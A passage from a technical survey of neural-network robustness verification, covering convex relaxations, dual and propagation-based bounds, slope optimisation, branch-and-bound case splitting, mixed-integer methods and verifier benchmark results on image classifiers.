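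The later layers do matter if the outputs are restricted. In experiments on randomly initialised networks with the output fixed at 0, the procedure that keeps everything reduced the average distance between lower and upper bounds from 1.26 to 0.95. The other procedures reduced it by less than 2%. In an oil-production problem with ten networks, the procedure that keeps everything took almost three hours to compute bounds for the deeper networks, after which the solver needed five seconds. With interval bounds, the solver found no solution in an hour. The long computation can be worthwhile when the same bounds are reused for many later problems, but a robustness verifier needs new bounds for every image.

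### Bounds from the dual

A linear program has a companion problem, its dual, whose variables are weights on the constraints. We can see how it works by maximising $y_1 - y_2$ for the two copied nodes. Their triangles include the inequalities

$$y_1 \le \tfrac12(x + 1), \qquad y_2 \ge 0, \qquad y_2 \ge x.$$

Give the first inequality weight 1 and each of the others weight ½. Adding them up gives

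$$y_1 - y_2 \;\le\; \tfrac12(x+1) - \tfrac12 x \;=\; \tfrac12.$$

This proves the bound without solving anything. Other weights also give valid bounds, though usually looser ones. For example, if we put the whole weight for $y_2$ on $y_2 \ge 0$, we get $y_1 - y_2 \le \tfrac12(x+1) \le 1$. The dual problem is to find the weights that give the tightest bound.

For a whole network, let $\underline\sigma$ and $\overline\sigma$ be the convex underestimator and concave overestimator of the activation function. Salman and colleagues attach multipliers $\mu$ to the affine equations and nonnegative multipliers $\underline\lambda$ and $\overline\lambda$ to the two inequalities of each node. The bound is then the minimum of

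$$c \cdot y^{(K)} + c_0 + \sum_k \Big[ \mu^{(k)} \cdot \big(z^{(k)} - W^{(k)}y^{(k-1)} - b^{(k)}\big) - \underline\lambda^{(k)} \cdot \big(y^{(k)} - \underline\sigma(z^{(k)})\big) + \overline\lambda^{(k)} \cdot \big(y^{(k)} - \overline\sigma(z^{(k)})\big) \Big]$$

over all inputs in $X$, all pre-activations between their bounds and all outputs $y^{(k)}$, without the constraints that now have multipliers. At a point that satisfies those constraints, the added terms are zero or negative, so this minimum cannot exceed the relaxed minimum. A dual algorithm can therefore stop at any time and return a sound bound, whereas a solver that stops early with a feasible point of the original program has only an upper limit on the relaxed minimum.

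### Two theorems and a common ceiling

Salman and colleagues prove that the best dual bound equals the relaxed minimum. They assume that $\underline\sigma$ and $\overline\sigma$ have a finite Lipschitz constant between the node's bounds, which limits how steep they can be. For triangles over a box, the result already follows from standard linear programming theory, but relaxations with curved boundaries need the theorem.

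The usual proof of strong duality for nonlinear convex problems relies on Slater's condition, which here requires a point that satisfies all the inequalities strictly. A network can easily violate this condition. For example, if a node's pre-activation is always −1 but its computed bounds are −1 and 1, the only feasible point is the corner of the triangle where the upper and lower edges meet. Salman and colleagues instead prove that a small change to the constraints can lower the optimum by at most a fixed multiple of that change.

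Their other theorem shows that a dual method proposed by Dvijotham and colleagues in 2018 has the same best value as the tightest relaxation in Salman and colleagues' framework, which for a ReLU network has a triangle at every node. The method takes the dual of the original nonconvex problem, with multipliers on the equation $y = \sigma(z)$ itself, and does not use the triangle explicitly. The theorem assumes that the activation layers are non-interactive, as ReLU layers are, and that $\underline\sigma$ and $\overline\sigma$ are the convex and concave envelopes.

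The multipliers split the problem into a separate subproblem for each node, which is to minimise a linear function of that node's $z$ and $\sigma(z)$ over the interval from $l$ to $u$. A linear function has the same minimum over a graph as over the graph's convex hull, so using the real ReLU instead of the triangle does not change the bound.

The copied nodes show what goes wrong. To maximise $y_1 - y_2$, give the equations $z_1 = x$ and $z_2 = x$ the multipliers ½ and −½. Since $\max(0,z) - \tfrac12 z = \tfrac12|z|$, the objective becomes

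$$y_1 - y_2 + \tfrac12(x - z_1) - \tfrac12(x - z_2) \;=\; \tfrac12|z_1| - \tfrac12|z_2|.$$

The two pre-activations can now vary independently, so the maximum is ½, reached at $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$. Both nodes compute an exact ReLU, but at different inputs. By the theorem, no other multipliers can give a bound below ½.

Together, the theorems show that, for given $l$ and $u$, neither of the two duals can give a tighter bound than the triangle program's optimum. The same limit applies to methods that solve the triangle program or either dual only approximately, including the verifiers Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly, and a dual algorithm that Wong and Kolter published in 2018. A better algorithm within this framework can only approach the limit, and in Salman and colleagues' experiments the exact optimum was only slightly better than the fast dual algorithm's bound. The limit also holds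 for sigmoid, hyperbolic tangent and step activations, and for max pooling over windows that do not overlap.

The ceiling depends on $l$ and $u$. If a method computes tighter values for them outside the framework, for instance by treating the earlier ReLUs exactly, the same triangle program can give a better bound.

### Propagating lines back to the input

Most fast verifiers keep only two lines for each unstable node, a lower line $\alpha z$ with slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the triangle's upper edge. They use the lines to rewrite the objective as a linear function of the input. Salman and colleagues describe the procedure, which for a lower bound goes as follows:

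1. Write the objective as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output that has a positive coefficient with its lower line, and each output that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. The result is a linear function of the layer's pre-activations that is nowhere above the objective.
3. Substitute $z = Wy + b$ and collect the terms. This gives a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs.
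4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the signs of the collected coefficients, until only the input $x$ remains.
5. Minimise the final expression $A \cdot x + d$ over the input set. For a box of half-width $\epsilon$ around $x^0$, the minimum is $A \cdot x^0 + d - \epsilon \sum_j |A_j|$.

For an upper bound, we swap the lower and upper lines in step 2 and maximise in step 5. The verifier must first run the procedure for every node in the earlier layers to find that node's $l$ and $u$, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of layers.

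A network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two hidden layers shows the steps. The first layer computes $y_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $y_2 = \max(0, -x)$, and the rest is

$$y_3 = \max(0,\; y_1 + y_2 - \tfrac12), \qquad y_4 = \max(0,\; y_1 - y_2), \qquad f = 2y_3 - y_4.$$

We want an upper bound on $f$, whose true maximum is 1, at $x = -1$.

The upper lines of the first layer are $y_1 \le \tfrac12(1 + x)$ and $y_2 \le \tfrac12(1 - x)$, and we take slope 0 for the lower lines. The upper lines sum to 1 because $x$ cancels, so the pre-activation of $y_3$ lies between −½ and ½, although interval arithmetic would allow it to reach 1.5. The pre-activation of $y_4$ lies between −1 and 1.

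Now we can bound $f$. The coefficient of $y_3$ is positive, so we use its upper line, which gives $2y_3 \le y_1 + y_2$. The coefficient of $y_4$ is negative, so we use its lower line, $y_4 \ge \alpha(y_1 - y_2)$. After collecting terms,

$$f \;\le\; (1-\alpha)\,y_1 + (1+\alpha)\,y_2 .$$

Neither coefficient is negative, so both outputs take their upper lines:

$$f \;\le\; \tfrac12(1-\alpha)(1+x) + \tfrac12(1+\alpha)(1-x) \;=\; 1 - \alpha x \;\le\; 1 + \alpha .$$

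With slope 0 for $y_4$, the bound is 1, which is exact. With slope 1 it is 2, and interval arithmetic gives 3.

Interval arithmetic is this procedure taken back only one layer, with the remaining outputs then replaced by their intervals, so it misses cancellations such as the one between $y_1$ and $y_2$. Full propagation uses only matrix operations, with no solver, and Chiu and colleagues report that such methods scale to networks with millions of nodes.

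Several methods do the same calculation with different slopes. Fast-Lin, DeepZ and Wang and colleagues' Neurify all use the parallel band. CROWN and DeepPoly are not restricted to this band and produce the same bounds as each other. Wong and Kolter derived their algorithm from the dual, but Salman and colleagues show that, with matching slopes, it gives the same bounds as Fast-Lin or CROWN.

### Optimising the slopes

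The best slope depends on what the rest of the network does with a node's output. For the difference of the two copied nodes, propagation replaces $y_1$ with its upper line and $y_2$ with its lower line:

$$y_1 - y_2 \;\le\; \tfrac12(x+1) - \alpha x \;=\; \tfrac12 + (\tfrac12 - \alpha)\,x \;\le\; \tfrac12 + |\tfrac12 - \alpha| .$$

Slopes of 0 and 1 both give a bound of 1. A slope of ½ gives ½, the value of the linear program.

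CROWN and DeepPoly set each slope from the node's own $l$ and $u$, so that the line stays close to the ReLU. This cannot identify the right slope here. The area between the ReLU and the line is

$$\tfrac12\big(\alpha\, l^2 + (1-\alpha)\,u^2\big),$$

which is ½ for every slope when $l = -1$ and $u = 1$. All the lower lines are equally close to the ReLU by this measure, although the final bounds differ by a factor of two.

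Slope optimisation chooses the slopes by their effect on the final bound. α-CROWN, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2021, adjusts all the slopes by gradient steps and moves any that leave the range back to between 0 and 1. For the copied nodes, the bound is $1 - \alpha$ when the slope $\alpha$ is below ½, so a search that starts at 0 moves towards ½.

Chiu and colleagues write the method as a recursion. Let $\varphi_k(c)$ be a lower bound on $c \cdot y^{(k)}$, and let $g(\alpha) \cdot z + h(\alpha)$ be the linear function that the chosen lines give for layer $k$. Then

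$$\varphi_k(c) = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \Big[ \varphi_{k-1}\big(W^{(k)\top} g(\alpha)\big) + b^{(k)} \cdot g(\alpha) + h(\alpha) \Big].$$

The recursion uses $\varphi_{k-1}$ twice, because it also supplies the $l$ and $u$ from which the lines of layer $k$ are built.

Each slope corresponds to a choice of dual weights. A line with slope $\alpha$ is the weighted average of the triangle's two lower edges, with weight $\alpha$ on $y \ge z$ and $1 - \alpha$ on $y \ge 0$. The calculation that proved $y_1 - y_2 \le \tfrac12$ gave these edges equal weights, equivalent to slope ½. If $l$ and $u$ are no tighter than the triangle program itself implies, the best slopes therefore reach the program's optimum. A verifier can approach that optimum by optimising slopes, without a linear-programming solver, but it cannot get a tighter bound with the same $l$ and $u$.

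### Why closer lines can give a looser bound

In a linear program, shrinking a node's convex set cannot loosen the bound. Under propagation, it may, because the verifier keeps only one line above the curve and one below, and a line that is closer to the curve on average may be further away at the point that determines the bound.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1. Two nodes apply the logistic function $\sigma$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, to $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$. The margin between the two classes is

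$$-\sigma(x_1 + x_2) + 7\,\sigma(x_1 - x_2).$$

It always increases with $x_1$ and decreases with $x_2$, so its true range is about 0.334 to 5.666. The network is therefore robust, and a verifier has to show that the lower end is positive.

Each pre-activation $z$ lies between −2 and 2. The table compares three choices of lines.

| Lines for each node | Lower line | Upper line | Bounds on the margin |
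|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel lines with the least area | $0.204z + 0.472$ | $0.204z + 0.527$ | −0.079 to 6.073 |
| Tangents at the two ends | $0.104z + 0.329$ | $0.104z + 0.670$ | 0.177 to 5.817 |
| Lines chosen for the whole network | differ by node | differ by node | 0.307 to 5.693 |

The tangents prove robustness and the parallel lines do not, even though the parallel lines are only 0.055 apart and the tangents are 0.341 apart. The margin is lowest at $x_1 = -1$ and $x_2 = 1$, where the node with weight 7 has $z = -2$. There the tangent has height 0.121, almost the same as the curve, but the lower parallel line has height 0.064, and the weight multiplies that line's error by 7. The parallel lines are closer in the middle of the interval, but that does not help here.

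Zhang and colleagues also compared three existing verifiers, each with its own rule for choosing lines, on 20 networks with S-shaped activations. They measured the average perturbation size each could certify over 100 images. VeriNet, which in some cases chooses lines by area, did best on 13 networks, and DeepCert did best on the other seven. These two differed by less than 3% on every network, so the comparison mainly shows that neither rule is reliably better. The example above is stronger evidence that closeness at a node is the wrong criterion.

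They therefore define tightness by the final output range. For one hidden layer, a gradient search can find suitable lines, and it produced the third row of the table. With more layers, the problem is no longer convex, because the lines chosen in one layer change $l$ and $u$ in the next.

Choosing lines node by node gives the tightest output range when all weights after the first layer are nonnegative and each input's weights into the first layer have the same sign. Every node then reaches its maximum at one corner of the input box and its minimum at the opposite corner, so lines that touch the curve at the ends of each interval introduce no error at those corners. These conditions are restrictive, and even plain interval arithmetic gives the exact range of every output on such a network.

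### Keeping the shape of a layer's pre-activations

Chiu and colleagues distinguish two sources of error in propagation. Geometric loss comes from replacing a layer's real set of pre-activations with a larger, simpler set, and functional loss comes from using a linear bound that is not the best one for that simpler set. Over a box, some choice of slopes in α-CROWN reproduces the exact minimum of a weighted sum of ReLUs, so α-CROWN has no functional loss within a layer, and all its error there comes from using the box.

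For perturbations of limited Euclidean length, SDP-CROWN reduces this error by using an axis-aligned ellipsoid. The ellipsoid is still too wide in the direction where the real set is narrowest. The excess factor is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the rescaled weight matrix. SDP-CROWN also takes its slopes from α-CROWN, so it has functional loss when the ellipsoid is not centred at zero.

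Affine-image propagation, the 2026 method, changes both steps. It keeps the set $\{Wx + b\}$ itself, with $x$ in the previous layer's ellipsoid, and lets the slope of the linear bound take any value. This set is exact in the first layer, and in later layers the only geometric loss comes from the previous layer's ellipsoid. The condition that replaces the large semidefinite constraint is quick to check in convolutional layers. Most of the matrix entries are zero there, because two inputs interact only if they appear in the same window.

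The bound can be loose even when the method keeps the exact shape, as happens again with the copied nodes. Their pre-activations fill the diagonal segment $z_1 = z_2$, which the affine image describes exactly, but the best bound on $y_1 - y_2$ that the method's main theorem can give is still ½. All of this error is functional, since there is no geometric loss.

The gains in experiments were nevertheless large. The next table covers five convolutional networks trained without limits on how strongly they amplify small changes. For each method, it gives the share of images verified without splitting nodes into cases and the average time per image. The last column gives the share of images for which an attack found no counterexample.

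| Network | Radius | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, normal training | 0.15 | 3% (2.3 s) | 42% (8.4 s) | 69% (10.1 s) | 98% |
| Digits, adversarial training | 0.25 | 0% (2.5 s) | 33% (7.8 s) | 90.5% (4.4 s) | 98.5% |
| Photographs, normal training | 8/255 | 5% (2.3 s) | 34.5% (7.4 s) | 51.5% (21.1 s) | 75.5% |
| Photographs, adversarial training, network 1 | 32/255 | 0.5% (2.5 s) | 9% (8.0 s) | 39.5% (24.6 s) | 63.5% |
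| Photographs, adversarial training, network 2 | 32/255 | 0.5% (2.5 s) | 14.5% (7.3 s) | 37.5% (20.9 s) | 53% |

On the photographs, the new method took about three times as long as SDP-CROWN. On nine other networks, whose training did limit amplification, the aligned shapes were already nearly tight, and the gain was only 2 to 11.5 percentage points.

Chiu and colleagues also tested the changes one at a time. On the networks without such limits, freeing the slopes tightened SDP-CROWN's bounds, and adding the affine image tightened them further. The advantage grew with the size of the perturbation. In these tests, the method used the affine image only in the first layer. All the experiments used perturbations of limited Euclidean length, so they do not show how much the method would gain on the boxes of inputs that most robustness tests use.

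## How large the gap is, and how case splitting closes it

In 2019, Salman and colleagues made the reference measurement of the relaxation gap on trained networks, using more than 22 CPU-years to solve the triangle relaxation exactly on image classifiers. They found that the gap depends heavily on how the network was trained. When the gap is large, verifiers split the problem into cases, which gives the exact answer given enough time.

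### The 2019 measurement

Salman and colleagues used two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). On MNIST they measured robust error, the share of test images for which some input in the box gets the wrong label. An attack gives a lower bound on this share by finding such inputs. The share of images that a verifier fails to certify is an upper bound. A mixed-integer solver can give both bounds, which are equal if it finishes every image. The researchers limited the solver to 3,600 seconds.

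The next table covers networks with two hidden layers of 100 nodes. The fast dual method is Wong and Kolter's 2018 algorithm. Attack training trains the network on perturbed images that an attack has found, and certified training trains it to lower the error bound that the fast dual method computes.

| Training | Radius | Error without perturbation | Robust error, at least | At most: mixed-integer | At most: triangle program | At most: fast dual |
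|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 2.05% | 10.16% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Normal | 0.05 | 2.05% | 53.37% | 94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| Attack | 0.03 | 1.53% | 4.18% | 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Attack | 0.1 | 3.33% | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 4.09% | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 39.22% | 59.85% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

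For the attack-trained network at radius 0.1, the true robust error is between 16.25% and 34.37%, but the triangle program can only prove that it is at most 61.59%. So for at least 27% of the test images, the network is robust but the best triangle-based bound cannot prove it. Replacing the fast dual method with the exact linear program lowers the upper bound by about ten percentage points, much less than the remaining gap.

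For the network given certified training at the same radius, the triangle program's bound on the robust error is less than three points above the exact value of 14.45%. This network is more robust than the attack-trained one, whose robust error is at least 16.25%. The fast dual method greatly exaggerates the difference, with upper bounds of 18.32% for the certified network and 71.34% for the attack-trained one. Certified training at larger radii reduces accuracy on unperturbed images, and the network trained at 0.3 misclassifies 39% of them.

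### The gap in certified radius

Salman and colleagues also looked for the largest box around an image within which a network's label cannot change. They tested larger networks here, including convolutional ones and one with nine layers of 500 nodes. Binary search with a verifier gives a radius that is certainly safe, and binary search with an attack gives one that is certainly too large.

On MNIST, the attack's radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for networks with normal or attack training, and less than 1.5 times for networks with certified training. For the nine-layer network with attack training, which was near the top of the 1.5-to-5 range, the triangle program certified an average radius of 0.0285, while the attack succeeded at 0.129.

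These ratios come from only ten images per dataset, because bounding every node with linear programs takes a long time. They also include any weakness of the attack, since the true radius may be anywhere between the two numbers. This weakness was small in the robust-error experiment, where the attack was at most 2.6 points below the exact value when the mixed-integer solver found it.

For a small convolutional network with normal training, the fast dual method certified an average radius of 0.0150. Solving only the final linear program exactly raised this to 0.0163, and also using linear programs to bound every hidden node's pre-activation raised it to 0.0189. Most of the improvement came from these tighter pre-activation bounds.

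### What the contrast between training methods shows

On MNIST, the triangle relaxation is loose on some networks and nearly exact on others of the same size. Certified training can cause this difference because each step can improve the relaxed bound by making unstable nodes stable or giving less weight to nodes with large triangles. Attack training uses only concrete inputs, so it does not penalise large triangles.

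The gap is also present before training, in networks with random weights, where the median ratio between the two radii ranged from about 1.7 to 4. Normal training therefore does not create the gap, though it does not remove it.

The contrast is weaker on CIFAR-10. For the small convolutional network, the median ratio was about 1.8 with certified training and 1.3 with attack training. Certified training still gave a certified radius 2.8 times that of the attack-trained network, but the radius at which the attack succeeded grew even more. A small gap is therefore not a reliable sign of a robust network.

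Salman and colleagues conclude that their barrier may not matter to someone who can choose how to train the network, since training can make the relaxation accurate. It matters more for a network that is already trained. They suggest that one way around the barrier is to combine the relaxation with a search that splits unstable nodes.

### Branch and bound

This search is called branch and bound. To prove that a margin is positive, it works as follows:

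1. Relax the whole problem and compute a lower bound. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete.
2. Otherwise, choose an unstable node and create two cases. In one, $z \le 0$ and $y = 0$. In the other, $z \ge 0$ and $y = z$.
3. In each case, recompute the pre-activation bounds, relax the nodes that are still unstable, and compute a new lower bound.
4. Discard a case if its bound is positive or if no input satisfies its constraints. The lower bound for the whole problem is the lowest bound among all the cases.
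5. Split the remaining cases in the same way until none are left or a real input with a negative margin turns up.

To find the exact minimum, we instead discard a case when its bound is at least as high as the lowest output found so far on a real input.

The two copied nodes need only one split. Both compute $\max(0, x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, and the triangle relaxation bounds their difference between −½ and ½. If we split at $x = 0$, both outputs are 0 in the left half and $x$ in the right half. The lower and upper bounds on their difference are then both 0, which is exact.

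This depends on recomputing the bounds in step 3. Suppose we split the first node but keep the second node's old triangle, $\max(0,x) \le y_2 \le \tfrac12(x+1)$. Then $y_1 = 0$ in the left half and $y_1 = x$ in the right half, but in both halves the triangle still allows $y_2 = \tfrac12$ at $x = 0$. The upper bound on $y_1 - y_2$ becomes exact, but the lower bound stays at $-\tfrac12$.

A linear program can include the constraint $x \le 0$ directly. A verifier that propagates lines back to the input box needs another way to use it, and β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, attaches a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$ to the constraint. To bound the second node's pre-activation in the left half, note that $-\beta x \ge 0$ there, so

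$$z_2 = x \;\le\; x - \beta x \;=\; (1-\beta)\,x .$$

Raising $\beta$ from 0 to 1 lowers the bound over the box from 1 to 0, which proves that the second node is inactive. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches jointly for good values of these multipliers and of the slopes of the lower lines.

### Why splitting gets past the barrier between layers

Splitting also removes the error that remains with joint layer hulls. In the network with the two spikes, the first layer outputs $u_1$ and $u_2$, and the remaining layers compute $f = |u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$. The true minimum is 1, but every layer-by-layer relaxation gives 0 because it allows the midpoint of the two spike ends.

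Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the pre-activations of the first layer, and split on the sign of $z_1$. If $z_1 \le 0$, then $u_1 = 0$ and $f$ is at least 1. If $z_1 \ge 0$, the joint hulls give a lower bound of ½, and triangles rebuilt for this case give ¼. To prove that $f$ is always above 0.2, we could stop here. For the exact minimum, we split the second case again:

- If $z_2 \le 0$, then $u_2 = 0$, so $f \ge 1$.
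- If $z_2 \ge 0$, both nodes are linear and $u_1 + u_2 \le 1$, so $f \ge 2 - u_1 - u_2 \ge 1$.

Three cases therefore give the exact answer, even with the triangle relaxation. The two ends of the spike are now in different cases, so no relaxation can average them.

The same reasoning shows that the search always finds the true optimum. Each split makes one node stable in both of the resulting cases, and a network has finitely many nodes, so if the search discards nothing, every case eventually contains only stable nodes. A linear program then solves each case exactly. Together the cases cover all the inputs, so the lowest of their minima is the true minimum. Discarding a case early does not change this result, because the case's bound rules out any value lower than the best one already found.

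Splitting on $k$ unstable nodes can produce up to $2^k$ cases. Good bounds usually settle many of them early, but not always. The problem is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, a search that solves a polynomial-time relaxation in each case will sometimes need more than polynomially many cases.

### Fewer cases with a tighter relaxation

The MaxCut network for three joined points shows how the choice of relaxation affects the number of cases. Its true maximum is 2, but triangles and vector-input node hulls both give 3. Splitting on whether $x_1 \ge x_2$ makes both nodes of the edge between points 1 and 2 stable. The vector-input node hulls then give exactly 2 in each half, which ends the search. The triangles still give 3 in each half and need six cases, one for each order of the three inputs.

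For joint layer hulls, Mao and colleagues prove a general result about the number of cases. They compare two searches, both of which split unstable nodes but which close a case under different conditions:

- The search with a node-wise relaxation closes a case only when every node is stable.
- The search with joint layer hulls closes a case as soon as the set of reachable values after each layer is a convex polytope.

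Partition complexity is the largest number of closed cases that any order of splitting can end with. Mao and colleagues show that, for any ReLU network and any input polytope, it is never higher with joint hulls than with a node-wise relaxation.

The proof starts with any tree that the joint-hull search can produce and keeps splitting its final cases until all their nodes are stable. The network is then affine in each final case, so every reachable set is a convex polytope and both searches close the case. The result is a tree that the node-wise search can produce, with at least as many final cases as the original.

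The two searches need the same number of cases if the network has no unstable nodes. For the copied nodes, the outputs $(y_1, y_2)$ fill a line segment, which is a convex polytope, so the joint-hull search needs one case and the node-wise search needs two. The difference can be exponential, as in the usual network that computes the maximum of $d$ numbers. Each split leaves two problems of the same kind with one number fewer, and no node-wise triangle relaxation bounds them exactly. The node-wise search therefore goes through all $2^{d-1}$ cases, or 524,288 for 20 numbers, while the joint-hull search needs one.

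The theorem compares worst-case orders of splitting under these stopping rules. Unlike these rules, practical verifiers also discard a case as soon as its bound settles the question. The theorem also does not count the time per case, and a joint layer hull can take exponential time to compute. Mao and colleagues suggest using cheaper joint relaxations inside the search. They cite Ferrari and colleagues (2022), who found that applying such relaxations before splitting improved overall performance.

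### Where splitting stalls

Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) show in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* how far splitting gets on ordinary networks. They gave α,β-CROWN up to 2,000 seconds per image on six networks that are hard to verify, and added a seventh, much larger network whose training had made it easy to verify. The next table shows how many of the first 100 images each verifier proved robust. The last column gives the number of correctly classified images for which an attack found no counterexample. The other two verifiers, Refined β-CROWN and Hybrid MILP, also use mixed-integer programs.

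| Network | ReLUs | α,β-CROWN, 10 s limit | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5×100 | 500 | 33 | 40 | 77 | 77 | 90 |
| Digits, 8×100 | 800 | 23 | 28 | 65 | 71 | 86 |
| Digits, 5×200 | 1,000 | 46 | 50 | 87 | 88 | 96 |
| Digits, 8×200 | 1,600 | 35 | 37 | 75 | 83 | 91 |
| Digits, 6×500 | 3,000 | 41 | 44 | – | 84 | 94 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 16,634 | 34 | 42 | – | 51 | 62 |
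| Photographs, residual | 107,496 | 25 | 25 | – | 25 | 25 |

Raising the time limit from 10 to 2,000 seconds let α,β-CROWN verify only two to eight more images on the hard networks. The number of cases it can examine grows in proportion to the time, but the number it has to examine can double with each additional node it splits. Running 200 times as long therefore allows fewer than eight more splits along every branch of the search.

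The number of ReLUs is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. As in the 2019 experiment, training mattered more. The smallest network has 500 ReLUs, and half of its images remained undecided after 2,000 seconds. The residual network has over 200 times as many, yet α,β-CROWN settled every image in an average of two seconds. The tradeoff was low accuracy, as the residual network classified only 29 of the 100 images correctly.

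Other exact methods also performed poorly on the smallest network, even when allowed 10,000 seconds per image. A full mixed-integer program, with one binary variable for every unstable ReLU, verified 40 images, and Marabou verified 28. The verifier nnenum verified the most, 49, but took almost 5,000 seconds per image on average.

### Exact treatment of a few ReLUs at a time

Liao and colleagues solve many small mixed-integer programs to bound the nodes layer by layer, instead of running one large search for each output. Each program models only a few ReLUs exactly, with binary variables, and relaxes the others to triangles. The solving time is exponential only in the number of binary variables. The resulting bounds tighten the triangles in later layers.

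For the fully connected networks, the programs that bound nodes in the second hidden layer have 48 binary variables, those for the third layer have 21 to 24, and those for the fourth have 11 to 14. The number keeps falling with depth because programs for deeper nodes are larger, and it reaches 1 to 4 in the eighth layer. It rises to between 14 and 17 for the outputs, where accuracy matters most.

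With so few binary variables, it matters which ReLUs get them. The method first solves the linear program for a given bound, then uses the solution to score every ReLU. The score is an upper limit on how much the bound could improve if that ReLU were exact, so a ReLU with a very small score can safely stay relaxed. In one comparison, choosing by this score reached the same accuracy with 10 binary variables as a score that didn't use the solution reached with 22. In another, 4 variables chosen this way did as well as 24 chosen by an older rule based on weights and bounds.

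Hybrid MILP first runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds, which settles the easy images, and then applies the small mixed-integer programs only to the rest. On the six hard networks it left 8 to 15 of the 100 images undecided, compared with 20 to 58 for α,β-CROWN with the 2,000-second limit. Its average time per image ranged from 46 seconds on the smallest network to 417 seconds on the convolutional one, the largest of the six. α,β-CROWN averaged 373 seconds on the convolutional network, so Hybrid MILP was more accurate there but not faster. The hardware in this comparison also differed, since α,β-CROWN ran on a graphics processor with more than 4,096 parallel threads, while the mixed-integer programs used 20 processor threads.

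Refined β-CROWN applies the two techniques in the opposite order, first computing accurate bounds for the early nodes with full mixed-integer programs and then splitting cases. On the two five-layer networks, it verified almost as many images as Hybrid MILP. On the eight-layer networks, it could compute these accurate bounds for only a fraction of the nodes and verified six to eight fewer images. It did not scale to the next two networks.

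A full mixed-integer program would eventually be more accurate than a partial one, but it may take too long to be useful. Liao and colleagues ran the full program on one image for the convolutional network, with various time limits of up to 2,000 seconds. The partial program gave a better bound in less than a tenth of the time.

### Fewer binary variables than unstable nodes

Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, show that some unstable nodes do not need a binary variable at all. Their sign-absolute reformulation starts from the identity

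$$\max(0, z) = \tfrac12\big(z + |z|\big).$$

Suppose we minimise the output and a node in the last hidden layer has a positive weight. We can replace $|z|$ with a new variable $t$ that satisfies $t \ge z$ and $t \ge -z$. The minimisation pushes $t$ down until it equals $|z|$, so the node is exact without a binary variable. If the weight is negative, the minimisation pushes $t$ up instead, and we need a binary variable to keep $t$ equal to $|z|$.

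For a maximum, the roles are reversed. If we need both the minimum and the maximum, each node in the last hidden layer needs a binary variable in only one of the two problems, which halves the total number of binary variables for that layer. The number of cases also depends on the balance of signs. Suppose the layer has 20 unstable nodes and nothing before it is unstable. The standard encoding has up to $2^{20}$ cases in each problem, or about 2.1 million in all. With ten positive and ten negative weights, the new encoding has at most $2^{10}$ in each, or 2,048 in all. With 18 of one sign and two of the other, it has at most 262,148 in all. Xu and colleagues prove that the worst-case total is smallest when the numbers of positive and negative weights are equal or differ by one.

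In earlier layers, a node's output can raise one later pre-activation and lower another, so the sign of a single weight does not determine whether the node needs a binary variable. Xu and colleagues prove that, assuming P ≠ NP, these layers still need one binary variable per unstable node in general. However, finding a minimum requires none if all the weights after the first layer are nonnegative.

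Their verifier, LayerABS, applies the idea layer by layer. When it computes bounds for the nodes of one layer, it treats the previous layer as the last hidden layer of a smaller network, so the same saving applies. The tighter bounds then make more nodes stable in later layers.

The encoding alone cut verification time by up to 34.4% relative to a standard mixed-integer program. LayerABS reduced the time-out rate by up to 22% relative to MIPVerify (the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues), 53% relative to Marabou and 40% relative to β-CROWN. These are the largest reductions across the benchmarks, so typical gains are smaller.

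### Competition results and scale

Verifiers have competed annually in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) since 2020. Liao and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won four times in a row up to 2024, when PyRAT came second, Marabou third and nnenum fourth. MN-BaB, which combines branch and bound with PRIMA's joint relaxations, came second in 2022. The leading tools have thus relied on splitting with a fast relaxation rather than on the tightest relaxation available.

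A high rank does not mean that a verifier can handle difficult networks. The usual time limit is 300 seconds, and Liao and colleagues describe most of the problems as easy, taking tens of seconds. They have an interest in saying so, because their own method is for hard problems, but their results support it. The winning verifier left half the images undecided on a network with 500 ReLUs.

Splitting also did better on the convolutional photograph network, tested on a slightly easier set of images. PRIMA, which does not split, verified 38% of the images in an average of 344 seconds, while β-CROWN verified 46.5% in 32 seconds. GCP-CROWN, a cutting-plane method that Zhang, Wang and colleagues published in 2022, adds further constraints to this kind of search. It verified 48.5% in 58 seconds. An attack found no counterexample for 65% of the images, so about a sixth of the whole set remained undecided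 even with GCP-CROWN.

That network has about two million parameters. Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from 2025, has about a trillion, 500,000 times as many. Each proof for the photograph network also covers only one image, with each colour value changing by at most 2 steps out of 255.

These methods are hard to apply to language models, both because the models are large and because they multiply computed values together and use smooth activation functions. Fixing the signs of their pre-activations therefore does not make them linear. Splitting the input range of a smooth function tightens the bound, because the verifier relaxes the function over a shorter interval. But each piece is still curved, so the argument that finitely many splits lead to an exact answer no longer applies.
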